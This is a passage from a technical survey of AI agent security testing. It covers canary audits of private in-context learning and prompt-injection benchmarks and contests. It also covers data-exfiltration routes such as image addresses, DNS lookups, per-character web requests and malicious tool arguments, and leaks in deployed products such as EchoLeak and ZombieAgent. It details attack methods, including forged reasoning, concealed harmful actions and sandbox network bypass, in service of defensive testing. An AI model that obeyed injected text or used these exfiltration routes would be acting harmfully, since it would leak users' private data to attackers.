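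Romijnders and colleagues suggest using the method in agents that answer e-mail or help customers, but they test it only on single-token answers. The tokens of a longer output have to share the privacy budget. For a 50-token tool call with a total ε of 4, simple addition leaves 0.08 for each token, which makes each choice close to random unless there are many examples. An agent also makes several calls per task. For now, these methods are better suited to a narrow decision within an agent's work, such as which department should handle a complaint, than to the whole loop. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) avoids using up the budget with each token by adding noise to the model's internal activations, which only someone who runs the model can do.

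### Auditing with a canary

A proof of privacy applies to the method on paper, and the code may not match it. Instructions and output checks come with no proof at all. The ContextLeak audit by Choi and colleagues measures all of these defences in the same way. It has no connection with a malicious-tool attack that another group published under the same name in August 2026. The procedure is as follows:

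1. Create a canary, such as a random string of 64 letters and digits with a label attached.
2. Toss a coin. On heads, replace one record in the store with the canary.
3. Send a query designed to make the output depend on whether the canary is there.
4. Guess from the output whether it was.
5. Repeat many times with the same canary and query. Calculate the true positive rate (TPR), the share of runs with the canary in which the guess was "present", and the false positive rate (FPR), the same share for runs without it.
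6. Calculate a lower bound on ε as the larger of log(TPR/FPR) and log((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)), using natural logarithms.

The formula comes from the definition of differential privacy. For the outputs that lead the auditor to guess "present", the definition limits TPR to at most e^ε × FPR, ignoring δ, so ε must be at least log(TPR/FPR). Applying the definition to the outputs that lead to a guess of "absent" gives the other expression.

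If TPR is 0.5 and FPR is 0.1, the two expressions are log 5 = 1.61 and log 1.8 = 0.59, so ε is at least about 1.6. A system that is supposed to satisfy ε = 1 would fail the audit.

That conclusion needs enough runs to support it. If the rates came from 50 runs with the canary and 50 without, the 95% confidence limits would allow a TPR as low as 0.355 and an FPR as high as 0.218, and the bound would fall to 0.49. With 5,000 runs of each kind, the bound would be about 1.5.

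Choi and colleagues also compared random strings with strings of rare words and with false statements, such as the claim that the sun rises in the west. Random strings worked best overall, together with a query that presents the canary as a new task and asks for its label. Rewriting the queries with an automatic prompt optimiser improved detection only slightly.

### What the audits found

The audit detected the canary every time on all three large models when instructions were the only defence. It did the same when the defence was the GPT-5 output check that had stopped ordinary injection.

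The differentially private methods leaked less, and the leakage grew with ε. For Embedding-Space Aggregation with Llama 3.3 70B, the auditor's guesses were right 59% of the time at ε = 1, 75% at ε = 4, 88% at ε = 8 and 96% with no noise. Choi and colleagues found that both private methods reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks, while instructions and output checks barely reduced it. Some accuracy was lost even without noise, because each of the ten groups contained only two of the 20 examples.

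Xia and colleagues audited the same two methods with many more trials and reached a different conclusion about how much protection the methods offer at high ε. The table compares the claimed ε with the lower bounds that the audits measured.

| Claimed ε | Choi and colleagues, both methods, all models and tasks | Xia and colleagues, Report-Noisy-Max (news articles) | Xia and colleagues, Embedding-Space Aggregation (dialogue summaries) |
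|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 to 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.91 to 1.23 | 1.92 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.41 to 1.72 | 3.93 | 2.81 |
| 8 | 1.95 to 2.16 | 7.88 | 5.61 |
| 16 | not tested | 15.06 | 10.97 |
| No noise | 2.18 to 2.81 | not tested | not tested |

In ContextLeak, Choi and colleagues' leakage estimates level off above ε = 8, and they suggest that splitting the records into groups gives extra protection that the theory leaves out. But their calculation explains at least part of the plateau. They fixed FPR at 0.1, so log(TPR/FPR) can't exceed log 10, or about 2.3, and the other expression, log((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)), exceeds 2.3 only if TPR is above 0.91. Xia and colleagues also split the records, and their auditor saw only the final answer, while Choi and colleagues' auditor saw the noisy vote counts or the noisy average. Xia and colleagues still found leakage close to the full claimed amount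 for Report-Noisy-Max. A designer therefore can't count on a system with ε = 8 behaving like one with ε = 2.

*SnapAudit* could run so many trials because it simulates the noise separately from running the model. At its lowest randomness setting, a model gives nearly the same answers every time, so the auditor can record 10,000 sets of votes and then simulate the noise 400,000 times without calling the model again. This requires access to the system's code, which the system's developer has.

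These audits also found real faults. The standard formula for σ adds too little noise when ε is large, and an audit measured 17.3 at a claimed ε of 16. The original analysis of Embedding-Space Aggregation assumed that one record could move the average by at most 1, but the correct limit is 2/m for m groups. With a single group, this error halves the noise, and the audit measured 1.5 at a claimed ε of 1. With three or more groups, it adds more noise than necessary. Xia and colleagues then planted a common programming error, passing the variance to a function that takes the standard deviation. The audit measured 9.6 at a claimed ε of 8.

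An audit may find nothing because its query was poor. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ContextLeak audit was right at most 53% of the time, even without noise. Choi and colleagues concluded that small models follow the audit's instructions too poorly for it to work. But Xia and colleagues detected records almost perfectly on the same model, also without noise, using differently worded questions and ordinary records as canaries.

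The choice of attack matters as much. Romijnders and colleagues tested an unprotected prompt by checking how confidently the model labelled each record, and got an AUC of 0.60 for news articles and 0.64 for question types. Xia and colleagues got 0.99 or more in their classification systems by asking the model about the record directly. The two studies used different models and prompts, but a designer who ran only the confidence test could easily conclude that the prompt needed little protection.

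### From detecting a record to recovering it

An audit can detect canaries perfectly even if an attacker can't read the store. The strongest audit queries contain the canary, so the auditor already has the text and learns only one bit, whether it is in the store. Reading out a random string of 64 hexadecimal characters would reveal 256 bits. The GPT-5 check prevented the models from printing private examples in response to ordinary injection, which may be enough protection for a store of recipes or coding problems. But if the store holds a clinic's patient records, confirming that someone's record is there can reveal their diagnosis.

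A low ε limits recovery of a record as well as detection of its presence in the store, because anyone who could recover the record from the output could also tell that it was there. A low audit score is weaker evidence of protection, because it reflects only the attacks that the auditor tried.

An attacker can also combine many one-bit answers to recover private details. If an agent reliably answered questions about parts of a record, such as whether a patient's surname begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, an attacker could work out the name with about five questions per letter. Choi and colleagues tested only single queries, and they point out that existing private methods also cover one query at a time, so these results may not hold over a long conversation. A designer can test for this gradual leakage by planting a canary with an invented name and address and trying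 to recover it piece by piece, using as many queries as a real user could make.

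## Testing whether text returned by tools can redirect the agent

Outsiders who can't type into an agent's context can still get text into it through what the agent's tools return. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls it agent hijacking.

### From the observation to the action

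Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, describe an attack that starts with a request for reviews of a dentist:

1. The user asks whether the dentist has good reviews.
2. The agent calls a tool that fetches them.
3. The tool returns a review by the attacker, which contains an instruction to book an appointment.
4. The model reads the review along with the user's request and chooses its next action.
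5. If it chooses to call the booking tool, the application runs the call, and the user has an appointment they never asked for.

The failure begins when the model chooses its next action. The resulting call has the same form as one that serves the user, so the application cannot distinguish the booking from any other.

Stealing data takes two unauthorised actions, one to fetch the data and one to send it. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, a GPT-4 agent fetched the data in 32.7% of cases and sent it in 97.7% of those, so the whole theft succeeded in 31.9% of cases (0.327 × 0.977).

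### Why the model follows the text

In their work on role confusion, Ye and colleagues tested whether models use role tags to judge who is speaking. They wrapped passages of web text in the tags of five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and used them to train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Each passage appeared under all five roles, so the probes could learn only how the tags affected that activity, not how each role usually sounds.

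They then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening and changed the tags around the model's own reasoning.

| Tags around the reasoning | Average probability that the probe gave to "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags | 85% |

This was one conversation with one model, but a larger test on four open models gave a similar result. The researchers took user messages from 200 real conversations and put them inside tool tags, which is how an injected command reaches an agent. The probes still gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88% and never gave "tool" more than 20%.

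They also tested an agent with access to a command line and a file of secrets. The agent had to summarise a web page that contained a fake user command to upload the file. The command worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. When the page also contained forged reasoning in the style of the model's own thoughts, with the conclusion that the upload was allowed, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

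The quality of the forged argument made little difference. In chat tests, absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when another model rephrased the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues placed one command in 212 framings and made 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent. Before the model wrote anything, the probe scored how similar the command was to user text. Attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the score was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

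These results are strong evidence that models judge who is speaking partly by style. They are weaker evidence that role confusion explains prompt injection in general. The framings may have differed in other persuasive ways, and the probes covered only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Training can make a particular forgery less effective. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), direct injections with fake reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop doesn't show whether the newer model recognises where text comes from better or has only learned to spot this kind of attack.

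### Building the test

A test needs legitimate tasks, goals for the attacker and places to put the attacker's text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built all three into four simulated applications: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same application, which gave

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

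from 97 tasks and 27 goals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900 now.

The tester puts the attacker's text in a field that an outsider could plausibly write and that the agent will read, such as the body of an e-mail. If the agent never opens the e-mail, the case doesn't test whether it resists the attack. AgentDojo stores a correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so a tester can see which fields the agent needs to read.

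Ordinary code determines whether an attack succeeded by checking the simulated application after the run, for example to see whether money has moved. The agent's output is less reliable evidence, because the agent may quote an injected instruction without following it, or may follow one and not mention it. Debenedetti and colleagues also avoided using a language model as the judge, since text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

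For an agent that pays bills, one case could consist of four runs:

| Run | User's request | Content of the e-mail | What the code checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | Pay the November invoice | The invoice | The supplier received the right amount |
| Injection | Pay the November invoice | The invoice and an instruction to pay a stranger | The supplier received the right amount, and whether the stranger received anything |
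| Attacker's goal alone | Pay the stranger | The invoice | The stranger received the money |
| Helpful instruction | Pay the November invoice | The invoice and a request to quote its number | The payment quotes the number |

The run with only the attacker's goal shows whether the agent can carry it out. One goal in AgentDojo's travel application was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and e-mail the user's personal information to the attacker. This attack never succeeded against GPT-4o, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent often completed one of the two steps. They also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried.

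The helpful instruction reveals agents that ignore everything they read. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful third-party instructions like those in a project's setup guide.

AgentDojo reports the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed correctly under attack with no harmful side effects, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was met. All three figures are necessary. For example, an agent that stops at the first suspicious sentence never obeys an attacker, but a stranger can keep it from finishing its task by sending one e-mail. In the original tests, attacks lowered most models' task completion by 10 to 25 percentage points.

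Logging the query at which the agent read the injected text is also worthwhile. *INFUSE* (2026) ran 56 attack scenarios on 40 long tasks and 19 models. It reports that attack results varied with the length of the run, but doesn't treat length as the cause.

### Results from the early benchmarks

InjecAgent combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. With ReAct prompting, GPT-4 carried out the attacker's instruction in 23.6% of them. Adding a fixed sentence that told the agent to ignore its other instructions raised this to 47.0%. The same sentence lowered Claude 2's rate from 11.4% to 3.4%, so adding it doesn't always help the attacker. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to call tools followed only 6.6% of the attacker's instructions without the sentence and 7.1% with it.

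These models are now of historical interest, and the benchmark was simpler than AgentDojo. Each case starts after the agent has fetched the attacker's text, so the agent never has to plan a task. Zhan and colleagues excluded invalid outputs from their main attack success rates. If 40 of 100 runs are invalid and the attack succeeds in 15, the rate is 25% by this method and 15% if every run counts.

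In AgentDojo, small changes to the attack had large effects. A message that claimed to come from the user, and named both the user and the model, succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o. Getting either name wrong roughly halved the success rate compared with using no names. The rate also varied by application, reaching 92% in Slack, where attackers controlled much of the text that the tools returned.

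Most of AgentDojo's attack goals don't involve private information that the agent sees while working. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) adds goals that do to AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The injected text asked the agent to e-mail details such as the user's balance, address or password to the attacker. On most models, task completion fell by 15 to 50 percentage points and attacks succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 40% on Llama 4. In a larger set of 48 tasks, attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average.

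Success depended heavily on what the attacker asked for. Requests for a password alone failed on every model except Llama 4, while requests that didn't mention a password succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the attacker asked for a password and one other detail, success rates rose on most models, but largely because the study counted any leaked detail as a success. Only GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 leaked the password itself, in three and two of the 16 tasks respectively (18.75% and 12.5%).

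### Public contests

Unlike benchmarks, which reuse known attacks, contests pay people to invent new ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that the security company Gray Swan hosted in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

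*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest devoted to indirect injection. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. Code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. For an attempt to count as a success in most scenarios, a language model also had to judge that the agent's final reply gave no sign of the action, since users often read only that reply.

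Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The concealment rule lowered these rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions also passed the concealment check, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts (0.5% / 0.237).

A persistent attacker can succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

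Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. A stronger attacker can still exceed those rates. On a copy of the contest's scenarios, OpenAI compared human attacks on GPT-5.1 with attacks by GPT-Red, a model it had trained to write injections. People succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%.

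In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), contest participants hid instructions in e-mails to make an assistant call tools without authorisation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its indirect injection contest several times in 2026, most recently in August.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The 2025 contest's success rate depends heavily on the denominator. Its 62,000 successes are 3.4% of its 1.8 million attempts, but the published overall rate is 12.7%. That rate divides successes by user sessions, and a session can presumably contain many attempts.

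Some newer tests count several attacks as one trial. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers a Gray Swan tracker from December 2026, which measures how often an attacker compromises a model within 15 attacks.

| Source | One trial | Success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | One case with a valid output | The harmful call, or fetching and sending data | 23.6% (GPT-4) |
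| Debenedetti and colleagues | A user task paired with an attacker goal | The goal is met in the simulated application | 47.7% (GPT-4o) |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | A banking task paired with a request for data | Any sensitive detail leaks | About 20% (most models) |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | A user session | The agent breaks a stated policy | 27.1% (indirect attacks) |
| Dziemian and colleagues | One attempt | A harmful action, usually concealed | 0.5% to 8.5% |
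| iAfrica | Up to 15 attacks | The model is compromised | 2.3% to 94.3% |

The tracker's best result, 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, looks worse than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the contest. But if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

1 − 0.995¹⁵ = 7.2%.

Even this conversion doesn't make the results comparable, because the attacks and scenarios were different.

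A benchmark's choice of scenarios can determine the average attack success rate, and therefore how secure an agent looks. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) ran the same attacking program against the same defending program 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% in nine, including three in which it never succeeded.

To compare two agents, a tester should test both on the same cases, with the same success check, against attackers with the same knowledge and number of attempts. To test a change to one agent, the tester should keep everything else fixed.

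### What a fixed set of attacks misses

A successful attack proves that the agent is vulnerable, but an agent that resists one text may still follow another. An attacker can choose the best attack available, so the true risk is at least the success rate of the best attack in the test and may be much higher.

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, tested two injection techniques on a chatbot running ChatGPT 5.3. The first pretended the user's task was already complete and succeeded in 4 of 136 attempts (3%). The second presented the preceding conversation as a worked example for the model to imitate and succeeded in 121 of 168 (72%), though it requires the attacker to predict what the user will ask. Testing only the first technique would have made the chatbot seem fairly safe.

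Tests of defended agents can be even more misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two defences that change how the prompt is arranged. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a search program that repeatedly revised its attacks based on the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

A large collection of successful attacks may contain only a few techniques. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes two automated tools that produced thousands of successful attacks, many of them apparently the same few tricks reworded. One tool satisfied its own variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Reports should therefore count distinct techniques as well as successful attacks.

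If a tester has to use a fixed set of attacks, those that have succeeded against strong models are the most informative. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

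A better test lets the attacker, who may be a person or a program, see what the agent did, revise the injected text and try again, up to a stated limit. The report should give the share of cases broken after different numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100. This result is still a lower bound, because a more skilled attacker or a higher limit might break more cases.

### How much 20 failures prove

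Suppose a tester runs 20 attacks and all of them fail. The measured success rate is zero, but if the true rate were 16%, all 20 would still fail with a probability of 0.84²⁰, or about 3%. A common formula, the Wilson interval, puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval after n failures and no successes at

1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 23.84 = 16.1% for n = 20.

An exact calculation gives 16.8%. Both limits are two-sided; a one-sided limit, like the one applied earlier to 120 failed extraction attempts, would be 14%. The Wilson upper limit falls below 1% only after 381 failures in a row.

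Small tests are just as imprecise when some attacks succeed. In research that Help Net Security describes, attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded on at most 4 of 40 difficult tasks, or 10%. For four successes, the exact 95% interval runs from about 3% to 24%.

These formulas assume independent trials, but AgentDojo's 629 cases share 27 attacker goals. If an agent cannot carry out one goal, up to 40 attacks can fail for that reason. In the contests, a few skilled participants accounted for a large share of the successes. Confidence intervals that ignore this dependence are too narrow. One remedy is to calculate them by resampling whole tasks, goals or participants rather than single runs.

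Repeating a case helps catch attacks that fail on one run but succeed on another. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks didn't always work again even on the model they had originally broken. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of going unnoticed in one run but only a 12.5% chance in three. However, 60 runs spread over 20 cases provide less evidence about new attacks than 60 different cases would.

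## Finding the routes by which context leaves the agent

An injected instruction can make an agent collect private data, but the attacker gains nothing unless the data gets out. Willison (2025) calls the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but the first two are often essential to the agent's job. An e-mail assistant has to read its user's private messages, and anyone can send it an e-mail. The tester therefore needs to find every way out, including actions that don't look like sending data.

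An agent can leak context by reading a web page. To open a page, the agent sends the page's address to a server, and the address can contain data. If an injected instruction makes the agent add a customer's name to the end of an address, the name appears in the server's log, even if the page doesn't exist.

### Listing the exits

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) lists many of the routes attackers have used. The table adds others from the studies and incidents below.

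| Exit | How the data gets out | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Replies and posts | Someone other than the user reads what the agent writes | Public comments, shared conversations |
| E-mails and messages | The agent sends them to the attacker | The outbox |
| Web addresses | The agent opens an address that contains the data | The agent's web requests |
| Images and fonts | The application loads them when it displays the agent's output | Requests from the user's browser and the vendor's servers |
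| Links | The user clicks a link that contains the data | Links in replies |
| Name lookups | The computer looks up a server whose name contains the data | DNS logs |
| Files | Another program processes a file and loads an address in it | Requests from editors and document services |
| Shared records | The agent writes to a calendar or document that the attacker can read | The record's history |
| Tool arguments | The tool's supplier receives them | The log of tool calls |
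| Code | A program that the agent runs opens its own connection | Network traffic from the machine that runs it |

Name lookups can leak context and are easy to miss. Before a computer connects to a server, it looks up the server's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), and the lookup can reach a name server that the attacker runs. Any data in the name then gets out even if a firewall blocks the connection itself. In August 2025, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running most commands, but Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that a few network commands needed no approval and could leak data this way.

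An agent can leak context by writing a file, without making a network request itself. The Hacker News (2025) describes an attack on several programming assistants in which the agent reads a secret file and then writes a settings file that refers to a remote address. The user's code editor automatically fetches the address, sending the secret with the request.

To find the routes by which context leaves the agent, the tester can list every field that the model can fill in across the agent's tools, along with who receives it. The tester can then follow the agent's output through the rest of the application and note what other software does with it, such as loading images or converting documents.

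The tester can then plant a different canary in each source of private data. Acting as the user, the tester openly asks the agent to send each canary through each exit to a server that the tester controls. If a canary arrives, the exit is open, and an attacker only has to persuade the model to use it. If the model refuses, the tester should make the same call without the model to find out whether the application would have allowed it.

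A tool call can send data out while the agent's reply looks normal, so the reply is poor evidence of whether data leaked. *Silent Egress* (2026) therefore checks network traffic for leaks. A search of that traffic should look for canaries (marker strings planted in the context) in encoded as well as plain form, since an injected instruction can tell the agent to encode the data first. The search also has to cover traffic from the machine that makes the requests, which customers can't see on their own networks if the agent runs on its vendor's servers.

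### What agents pass to tools

A tool normally receives only the arguments that the agent gives it, such as the name of a city for a weather forecast. It may be able to read memory stored in files on the user's computer, but it can't read the current conversation unless the agent passes it on. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak: Exfiltrating LLM Agent Context via Malicious Tools*, studied how a malicious tool can get an agent to do this. Their ContextLeak attack (not the audit of the same name) has three conditions:

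1. The agent selects the malicious tool.
2. The agent passes its context to the tool as an argument.
3. The tool sends the argument to the attacker.

Jia and colleagues focused on the first two because earlier research had shown how malicious code can do the third. A tool that runs on its supplier's server doesn't need hidden code, since the supplier receives the arguments anyway.

A language model was trained to write the tool's name and description, using 800 simulated users in ten areas such as e-mail, medicine and finance. Each user had a request, three rounds of earlier conversation and three to five ordinary tools. The main test used 200 other simulated users from the same areas, with new requests, conversations and tool lists. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

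The study scores the recovery of requests and conversations as

1 − (edits needed to turn the argument into the original text) / (length of the longer text),

so a perfect copy scores 1. For tool lists, the table gives the share of tool names that the agent revealed. Both measures count only the cases in which the agent selected the malicious tool. The last column multiplies them by the selection rate to give an average over all users, assuming that nothing leaks otherwise.

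| What the attacker wanted | Tool selected | Recovery when selected | Recovery over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 92% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Conversation history | 89% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| List of installed tools | 86% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Agents may select a tool often without passing it much context. When the target was the tool list, an older attack, ToolHijacker, achieved a selection rate of 69% but recovered only 29% of the names.

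The attack also worked on six models that Jia and colleagues hadn't used in training. When it targeted the user's request, these models selected the malicious tool between 60% and 82% of the time, including 71% for GPT-5.1, and recovery was at least 0.91. In a separate test on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent selected the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases (95% confidence interval about 15% to 31%), with a recovery score of 0.77. Claude Code had 20 tools to choose from, far more than the agents in the main test, so its lower rate doesn't prove that it is better at recognising malicious tools.

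All these figures assume that the user has already installed the malicious tool, for example from a public directory. The study doesn't estimate how often that happens, so 92% isn't the risk to an ordinary user. Also, the agent usually called only the malicious tool, so the context usually contained no e-mails or files fetched by other tools. The results therefore don't show how much of that material an attacker could get.

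### How the tested defences did

Jia and colleagues tested four detectors on 200 malicious tool descriptions and 200 ordinary ones. The detectors wrongly flagged at most 2% of the ordinary descriptions, but they missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious ones. The description check in MCPScan, a scanner built specifically for MCP tools, missed every malicious tool. The malicious descriptions contained no obvious commands.

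They also tested three models with extra training against prompt injection, all based on Llama 3 8B. When the attack targeted the user's request, two of them reduced the selection rate from 43% to 8% and 10%, while the third left it at 42%. Jia and colleagues attribute the two improvements mainly to a loss of ability to use tools, but this doesn't fully explain them. Argument quality fell from 3.55 to 2.83 and 2.57 out of 10, but the share of cases in which the agent chose the right ordinary tool fell only from 18% to 15% and 17%. A model that chooses the right tool only 18% of the time is also a poor basis for judging these defences.

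Another possible defence is to check a tool call's arguments before the agent sends them. Jia and colleagues suggest this but don't test it, and they warn that strict filtering could block data that a tool needs. A flight-booking tool, for instance, needs the traveller's name and dates but not last week's conversation about a medical appointment. A tester can start by comparing each tool's arguments with what its task requires.

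### Hidden instructions in coding assistants

Tool arguments can also reveal the designer's hidden instructions. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested six programming assistants: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. Its ToolLeak method uses a tool that takes the assistant's hidden instructions as an argument. Many models that refuse to reveal these instructions in conversation will copy them into the argument, apparently treating it as an ordinary field to fill in. An attacker can do this on their own computer because every copy of the product has the same instructions.

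Xie and colleagues list five conditions for such a leak:

- The private text is in the context when the model writes the arguments.
- The attacker controls the tool's description.
- At least one required argument can hold free text.
- The attacker can see the arguments.
- Nothing reliably removes private text from them.

Testers can use the third condition to decide which tools to examine first. A free-text argument such as "notes" can carry a whole conversation, while one that accepts only a date can carry very little.

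ToolLeak recovered more than any other method for 18 of the 25 combinations of assistant and model. No method recovered anything for five combinations, four of which used GPT-5. In the other two, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking in conversation worked better. On Copilot with Gemini, ToolLeak recovered 13% of the sentences that at least one method found, while one conversational attack recovered 87%. Blocking leaks through tool arguments did little good while the agent could still leak context in its reply.

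The researchers couldn't see the true instructions, so these percentages don't measure how much of them each method recovered. If only one method recovers anything, it scores 100%, even if it recovers only a small part. The researchers had a better check in a simulation, where they gave models instructions from a public collection of leaked prompts. ToolLeak's output averaged 0.89 to 0.96 in similarity to these prompts, depending on the assistant, compared with 0.55 to 0.69 for the best alternative.

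A second attack used a tool's description and reply together to make the assistant run the attacker's commands, which would open most of the other routes by which context can leave. Newer versions of Claude Code and Cursor, which initially show the model only the names of tools and not their full descriptions, resisted this attack better. With the same two Claude models, the success rate fell from 60% and 70% to zero in Claude Code, and from 100% to 10% and 20% in Cursor. Because the models were the same, the improvement must have come from the applications or from chance. Each rate comes from only ten attempts, and the new versions may have changed in other ways. The published results for ToolLeak itself cover only older models.

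### Leaks in deployed products

Security researchers staged all the attacks in the next table, and the vendors have since fixed them.

| Case | Product | What entered | What could leave | Exit | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An e-mail | Any data in Copilot's context | Image address | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | An e-mail | Gmail messages | Web address | 2025 |
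| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | An e-mail or file | Data from connected services | A series of web addresses | December 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot for consumers | A link | Personal details, summaries of files | Requests to the attacker's server | January 2026 |
| Calendar invitation | Google Gemini | An invitation | Details of private meetings | A new calendar event | By January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | A link | E-mails, login codes, files | A request through Bing | June 2026 |
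| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An e-mail | E-mails and documents | Image address, generated file or code | September to November 2026 |

In the EchoLeak attack, the attacker sent an employee an e-mail with hidden instructions, and the employee didn't have to open it. McHugh explains that the e-mail repeated the instructions under many headings so that Copilot would retrieve it for questions on many subjects. Copilot then put private data into the address of an image, which the application loaded automatically. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack got past several protections in turn, including Microsoft's injection detector and a filter that removed links.

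The application allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, so Microsoft's server passed the data on to the attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, reported it in January 2025, four months before the fix. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers did not access sensitive user data.

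Researchers found similar relays in the same product in 2026. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that could steal e-mails, meeting details and login codes. TechRadar reports that the data left through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. According to The Next Web, the attack's severity score was only 6.5 out of 10 because the user had to click a link.

ReLeak, which the team behind EchoLeak published on 3 December 2026, needed no click and had three separate exits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes them:

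- Bing fetched an image address that contained the data.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file, and Microsoft's servers opened an address in it while processing the file.
- Copilot ran code that got around the network restrictions on its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs programs.

Researchers at Cato developed the ReLeak attacks themselves, and the company knew of no affected customers, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a campaign.

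A list of approved sites is only as safe as the services on those sites, so the tester has to check whether any of those services will fetch a URL on someone else's behalf. The rules on approved sites can also differ by type of content. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a route out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through fonts, which had looser rules.

Attackers can find a way around a fix, as happened with ChatGPT. In the ShadowLeak attack, its Deep Research agent read an e-mail with hidden text, added data from the user's Gmail account to a web address, and opened that address. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer couldn't have detected them on its own network. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from changing the addresses it was given. But Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that the security company Radware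 got around this rule with an attack called ZombieAgent. The attacker's e-mail supplied a fixed address for each character, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening the matching addresses in order.

Each request sends one of 37 characters (26 letters, ten digits and a space), which is log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits. A six-digit login code takes six requests, none of which contains the whole code. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* adds that the attack could save instructions in ChatGPT's memory and spread to other people by e-mail. Radware said that OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025 but didn't explain how.

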